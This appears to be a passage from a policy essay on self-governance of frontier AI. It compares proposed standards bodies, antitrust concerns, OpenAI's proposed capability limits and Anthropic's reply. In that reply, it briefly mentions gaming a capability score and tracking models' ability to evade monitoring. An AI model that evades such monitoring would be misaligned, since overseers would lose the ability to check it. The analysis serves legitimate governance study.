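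The issue became much more contentious in September. OpenAI asked Congress whether a joint slowdown could break the law (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A lawsuit then accused Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI of having already illegally agreed to slow development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This is an allegation, but it shows that the companies' lawyers had reason to worry.

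Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity. In October, the Trump administration described their request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller, a lawyer, took a middle position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Whether such work needs special protection was still unsettled in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) included a debate on it.

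Antitrust law serves political CSR by stopping a few companies from privately deciding how fast the public gets a new technology. But it also works against political CSR by discouraging those companies from discussing how much speed to give up for safety, one of the most important value questions they face. An exemption passed by Congress would have some democratic authority, but the safeguards in the July bill mostly test whether the companies' motives are genuine. They would not give people outside the companies and the Justice Department a say in whether a particular delay was worthwhile.

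Antitrust law also does not explain why the Forum's process is so closed. The Forum could invite civil-society groups to comment on its briefs, and could publish its replies, without asking any member to hold back a product. That would carry far less legal risk than an agreement about release dates.

### How far agreement on catastrophe goes

People who disagree about abortion, privacy and taxes can still agree that nobody should help a terrorist start a pandemic. Preventing such a pandemic is a public good, and competition discourages each company from paying for it alone. On this view, rivals who cooperate serve the public, and a long debate about values would only delay them.

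This is a strong defence of much that the Forum does, such as helping companies warn each other about security flaws. But in Palazzo and Scherer's theory, companies that provide public goods are doing political work, so they owe the public more explanation of their choices. This explanation is most needed when people who share a goal can still disagree about how much to sacrifice for it.

The Partnership's 2019 report, for example, cites a study of one risk assessment tool in which only 35 per cent of the defendants with the highest risk rating missed court or were arrested again before trial. Jailing all of them would therefore mean jailing about two people who would have come to court and not been rearrested for each one who would not. Everyone may want safe streets and fair trials, but a statistician cannot work out from the data whether that trade-off is acceptable.

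Setting an acceptable level of biological risk involves the same kind of trade-off, with much less reliable numbers. People who agree that pandemics are terrible can still disagree about how much risk to accept. A company also has a financial stake in where the limit is set, because it earns revenue from a release and would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

The Forum does not publish its members' objections or the replies to them, so its consensual orientation is best graded "not shown". Its members also control the agenda, so for now its work is better described as coordination than as deliberation. In a 2019 report, the Partnership concluded that policy questions such as detention thresholds "cannot and should not be answered by toolmakers alone", and it wanted policymakers, judicial leaders and the general public to take part. Five of the Forum's six members now belong to the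 Partnership, although the Partnership was careful not to attribute the report's views to any particular member.

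## Proposals for an AI standards body with power over its members

Neither the Partnership nor the Forum can make a company follow its guidance, and the Forum gives nobody outside the industry a vote. In 2026, several people proposed new bodies that could fix at least the first problem. Most modeled these bodies on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

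### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so it has more than 3,000 members. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

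When FINRA proposes a rule change, the public can comment before the SEC decides, and the process often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the public then has 60 days to comment and the SEC can reverse them. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

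The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. The board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

FINRA meets the standards set out earlier for coverage, procedural fairness and enforcement. It is less clear whether it meets the standard for inclusion. The rule requires public governors to have no business ties of certain kinds but does not require them to speak for investors, so a retired judge would qualify as readily as a consumer campaigner.

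FINRA has also been slow to use some of its powers. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a "restricted" label that FINRA can attach to high-risk brokerages to warn investors. FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities litigators found at least 13 that deserved it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. AI companies with billions of dollars in revenue could easily make the same calculation.

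Outside pressure has sometimes improved the system. After a 1994 scandal over stock dealers' price quotes, the SEC required more varied boards, including seats for the public that the industry had not volunteered.

### Thomas's plan to give the Forum legal powers

In April 2026 Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, called the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation. Every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to it. In his view it lacked the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that FINRA has.

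Under his plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every sufficiently large AI developer to join the Forum. The agency would recognise the Forum as the industry's self-regulatory organisation and have the final say over its rules and penalties. The rules would cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not issues such as job losses and copyright.

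Thomas gives an example of how the Forum would work under this proposal. A developer whose model scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk must run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The Forum's actual brief on biological risk requires none of these steps.

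Compulsory membership would also ease the collective action problem that Anthropic blamed for its policy change in February, because a careful company loses much less when every developer must meet the same standard. Because Congress would have created the arrangement, the companies could agree on safety standards without the antitrust risk they face now.

The board was a weak point in the April plan, which gave each company a seat and had the agency approve an unspecified number of independent directors. In July, Thomas revised the plan so that independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and member companies would elect the industry governors instead of holding one seat each. The supervising agency, not the self-regulatory organisation, would update the threshold that determines which developers must join, because established companies would have an interest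 in setting it to suit themselves.

The July plan gives more detail on how to stop the industry from writing one weak set of rules and never revising it. The supervising agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. It could also enforce the rules directly if the self-regulatory organisation failed to. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, making it less dependent on any single developer.

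But the plan gives companies a say in choosing their independent overseers. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, which is reasonable for a body that depends on cooperation. However, the industry governors could together keep out anyone with a record of opposing releases.

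### Google's and Hassabis's proposals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance in June 2026. Google's plan proposed a body called "FARO" with the same structure as FINRA. FARO would have covered foreign models too, and in the long run each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed with a personal essay on 14 July. As Kahn describes the proposal, the leading developers would fund a standards body. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, which builds software that anyone can use and modify. Companies would presumably have seats too. The body would determine which models count as "frontier" and test them for dangerous abilities, with help from government laboratories on national security matters.

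Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. Compulsory testing matters most for enforcement, because a developer that refused would lose the American market. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to the compulsory stage. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

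The proposal was popular in the industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, preferred it to direct federal regulation. This support makes the proposal easier to carry out but is poor evidence that it would restrain companies, since many would rather answer to a body they fund than to a government agency. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, dismissed it as a "self-serving roadmap".

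By then the White House was reviewing a similar idea that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, under which the SEC would be the supervisor. Thomas considered enforcement the least developed part of all these plans. Their backers broadly agreed that models should meet a standard before release, but had not said who would check this or what would happen if a developer disputed the result.

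Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but propose substantial changes. Nguyen was formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. They would separate defining "safe" from testing, and fund the definitions entirely from outside the AI industry. They compare company-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated and lost public trust in 2008. Organisations with a record of serving the public interest would do the testing, and companies would have to promise several years of funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones.

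### A Standards Authority without government oversight

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Digital Journal reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis.

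Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

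*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

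The Authority would have four main tasks:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the promises that developers have already made into specific practices;
- decide who is qualified to audit models and the companies that build them.

The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to do all the testing that frontier models need.

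These tasks would fill gaps. A common standard with qualified auditors, for example, would make it much easier to compare the Forum members' thresholds for biological risk. But the Authority's standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, the Authority could probably bind companies only by contract, and its most severe penalty might be expulsion. FINRA's threat of expulsion is effective because a brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade, whereas a developer expelled from the Authority could keep selling its models.

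The Authority's relation to the Forum is also unsettled. All three founders belong to the Forum, and the two bodies' aims overlap heavily. 李 describes the Authority as a version of the Forum that is better able to carry out its decisions and could take part in testing directly. Meta's opposition may help explain why the three founders did not strengthen the Forum instead, since Meta has a seat on its board. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

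As of early December 2026, the founders do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter, a list of members or a division of labour with the Forum.

### OpenAI's limits on capability and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while companies keep building more capable systems. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one.

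Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit. They also did not specify who would check that developers obeyed or what would happen to one that didn't. Yet the reports that OpenAI was helping to set up a body concerned with tests and audits had appeared two months earlier.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

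Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's equivalent curve, but gave three reasons why the measure would make a poor limit on its own.

His first objection is that perplexity measures only the first of two stages of training. In that stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored lower on capability,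 at 137 against 149. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also argued that a company could make its score look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Third, he objected that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. He proposed also tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

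Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* supports the first objection with separate evidence from models that anyone can download. At a fixed level of perplexity, their capabilities still grew about half as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this also holds for the leading closed models, which is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

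This exchange is better evidence of deliberation than anything in the Forum's public record. Two competitors gave reasons in public, disclosed information they would normally keep secret, and addressed the substance of a proposal. But both are companies, and neither has yet changed its position. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but proposed no way for it to do so.

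### How the designs score

The proposals can be graded only on their written designs. In the table, "not stated" means that the proposal leaves the point open, and "untested" means that only a working body could supply the evidence. The Google plan has no separate column because it shares its basic model with Hassabis's.

| Criterion | Thomas, July | Hassabis | Nguyen and colleagues | Standards Authority | OpenAI's limits |
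|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Fail | Fail | Partial | Not stated | Not stated |
| Procedural fairness | Pass | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Consensual orientation | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partial |
| Transparency | Partial | Not stated | Partial | Not stated | Partial |
| Coverage | Pass | Partial; pass if compulsory | Partial; pass if compulsory | Partial | Fail |
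| Efficacy | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partial |
| Enforcement | Pass | Partial; pass if compulsory | Partial; pass if compulsory | Partial | Not stated |

Some of these grades are close calls. Thomas's plan fails on inclusion only because it reserves no seat for civil society, though an independent governor could come from civil society. The Authority gets a partial grade for enforcement because it would qualify outside auditors, even though it has no stated penalties. OpenAI's limits fail on coverage because nobody has specified them, so no company can accept them.

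Thomas's plan would raise the Forum from a fail to a pass on both enforcement and procedural fairness, but it would not guarantee a place to anyone who speaks for the people at risk. Lawyers and engineers can design the rules, inspections, penalties and appeals that enforcement requires among themselves. Companies also have a reason to want enforcement because, as Thomas observes, each developer would like to see its rivals inspected. They do not gain in the same way from giving a vote to a patients' group.

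A binding rule also makes the lack of inclusion more serious, because the public then has to live with the body's judgement of acceptable risk.

### Which seats go to civil society

Thomas's July plan reserves no place on the board for civil society. Its only possible role is in helping to choose the first independent governors. Congress could either name them in the law or set up a selection committee of politicians and representatives from civil society, industry and the supervising agency. After that, the board would choose new members itself.

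The outsiders Hassabis mentions are technical experts and open-source developers. Open-source developers would bring useful disagreement, because strict rules on releasing models could hurt them more than the large companies. But they build AI too, and they would not represent people who never use it but could still die in a pandemic it helped cause.

The candidates under discussion for the Authority were mostly prominent people from government, investment and research. They included Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who runs the non-profit model-testing group METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The board's composition could still change, and 李 cautions that the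 working group had not approached all of the candidates. Several might well stand up to the founders, but none would be there to represent a group of affected people.

Only Nguyen and colleagues ask for reserved seats for public-interest organisations, along with seats for allied governments and protected funding to study effects on rights such as privacy. They argue that people will not trust a body that measures what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They also want a civil-society technology organisation to help draft the design. The Forum's founders offered roughly this in 2023 but do not seem to have done it. Nguyen and colleagues do not specify how many seats there should be or who would fill them, and if the board picked the organisations, it could choose ones unlikely to challenge it.

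One reasonable objection to reserved seats is that a pandemic or a large cyberattack could affect everybody, so it is hard to justify giving a seat to one campaigning group over another. An elected government is the natural representative of everybody, and on this view the supervising agency does more for inclusion than any number of charities on the board. Public comment on the rules would also help, because people whom no organisation represents could take part.

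The objection is strong for a body under government supervision, but it doesn't help people in other countries. The supervisor's priorities would also shift with politics. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the board, which the president could not dismiss, to keep the rules stable when administrations change. That gives the board's independent members a large public role and makes it harder to justify choosing them without public involvement.

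The objection fails altogether for the Authority as planned, because no agency would supervise it and it has so far promised no seats for civil society. This leaves the public no formal way to influence its rules.

### Whether speed and expertise justify a narrow board

The case for a small, expert body is serious. Developers know far more than outsiders about how they train and test their models, and a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which a government agency cannot pay. The technology changes faster than Congress can legislate, but a body that the industry funds and staffs could update a test within weeks. Some of the work also requires security clearance.

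Thomas adds that the alternative to such a body may not be calm regulation by an accountable agency. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations later ended both restrictions. A standing body with published rules would be more predictable, and in that respect fairer to both the public and the companies.

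These arguments justify expert staff much better than an expert board. In Thomas's own plan, technical staff draft the rules, separate inspectors carry out the tests, and the board approves rules and settles disputes. He concludes that board members need to be fluent in AI but don't have to be the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Hassabis has in mind. They need judgement, political sense and the ability to oversee people who may resist them. An experienced trade unionist or consumer advocate could have all of these.

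FINRA also shows that a standards body can act quickly without excluding the public. Its minor rule changes take effect before the public comments on them, so under the same procedure an AI body could adopt a new benchmark without waiting for a hearing. A decision to accept more risk would go through the slower procedure. This division suits AI fairly well, because what changes quickly is mostly technical detail.

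A more practical defence is that a wide board might never be formed, since the companies can leave any voluntary body they dislike. A narrow one could start work now and add outsiders later. This may be the best option available without legislation, and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative did improve after a similar start. But it improved under outside pressure, and the Forum dropped its promised advisory board without visible consequences. A founding charter could reduce the risk that outsiders are never added by setting a date for them to take their seats and barring the body from certifying models until they had.

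Legislators could also supply the missing authority without waiting for the industry. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California unveiled proposals that included independent monitors inside AI developers and emergency shutdowns. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released an updated bill that would set a federal minimum for AI law. An independent monitor would answer the complaint that companies check themselves. The details of the law would determine whether people outside the companies also decide what the monitor enforces.
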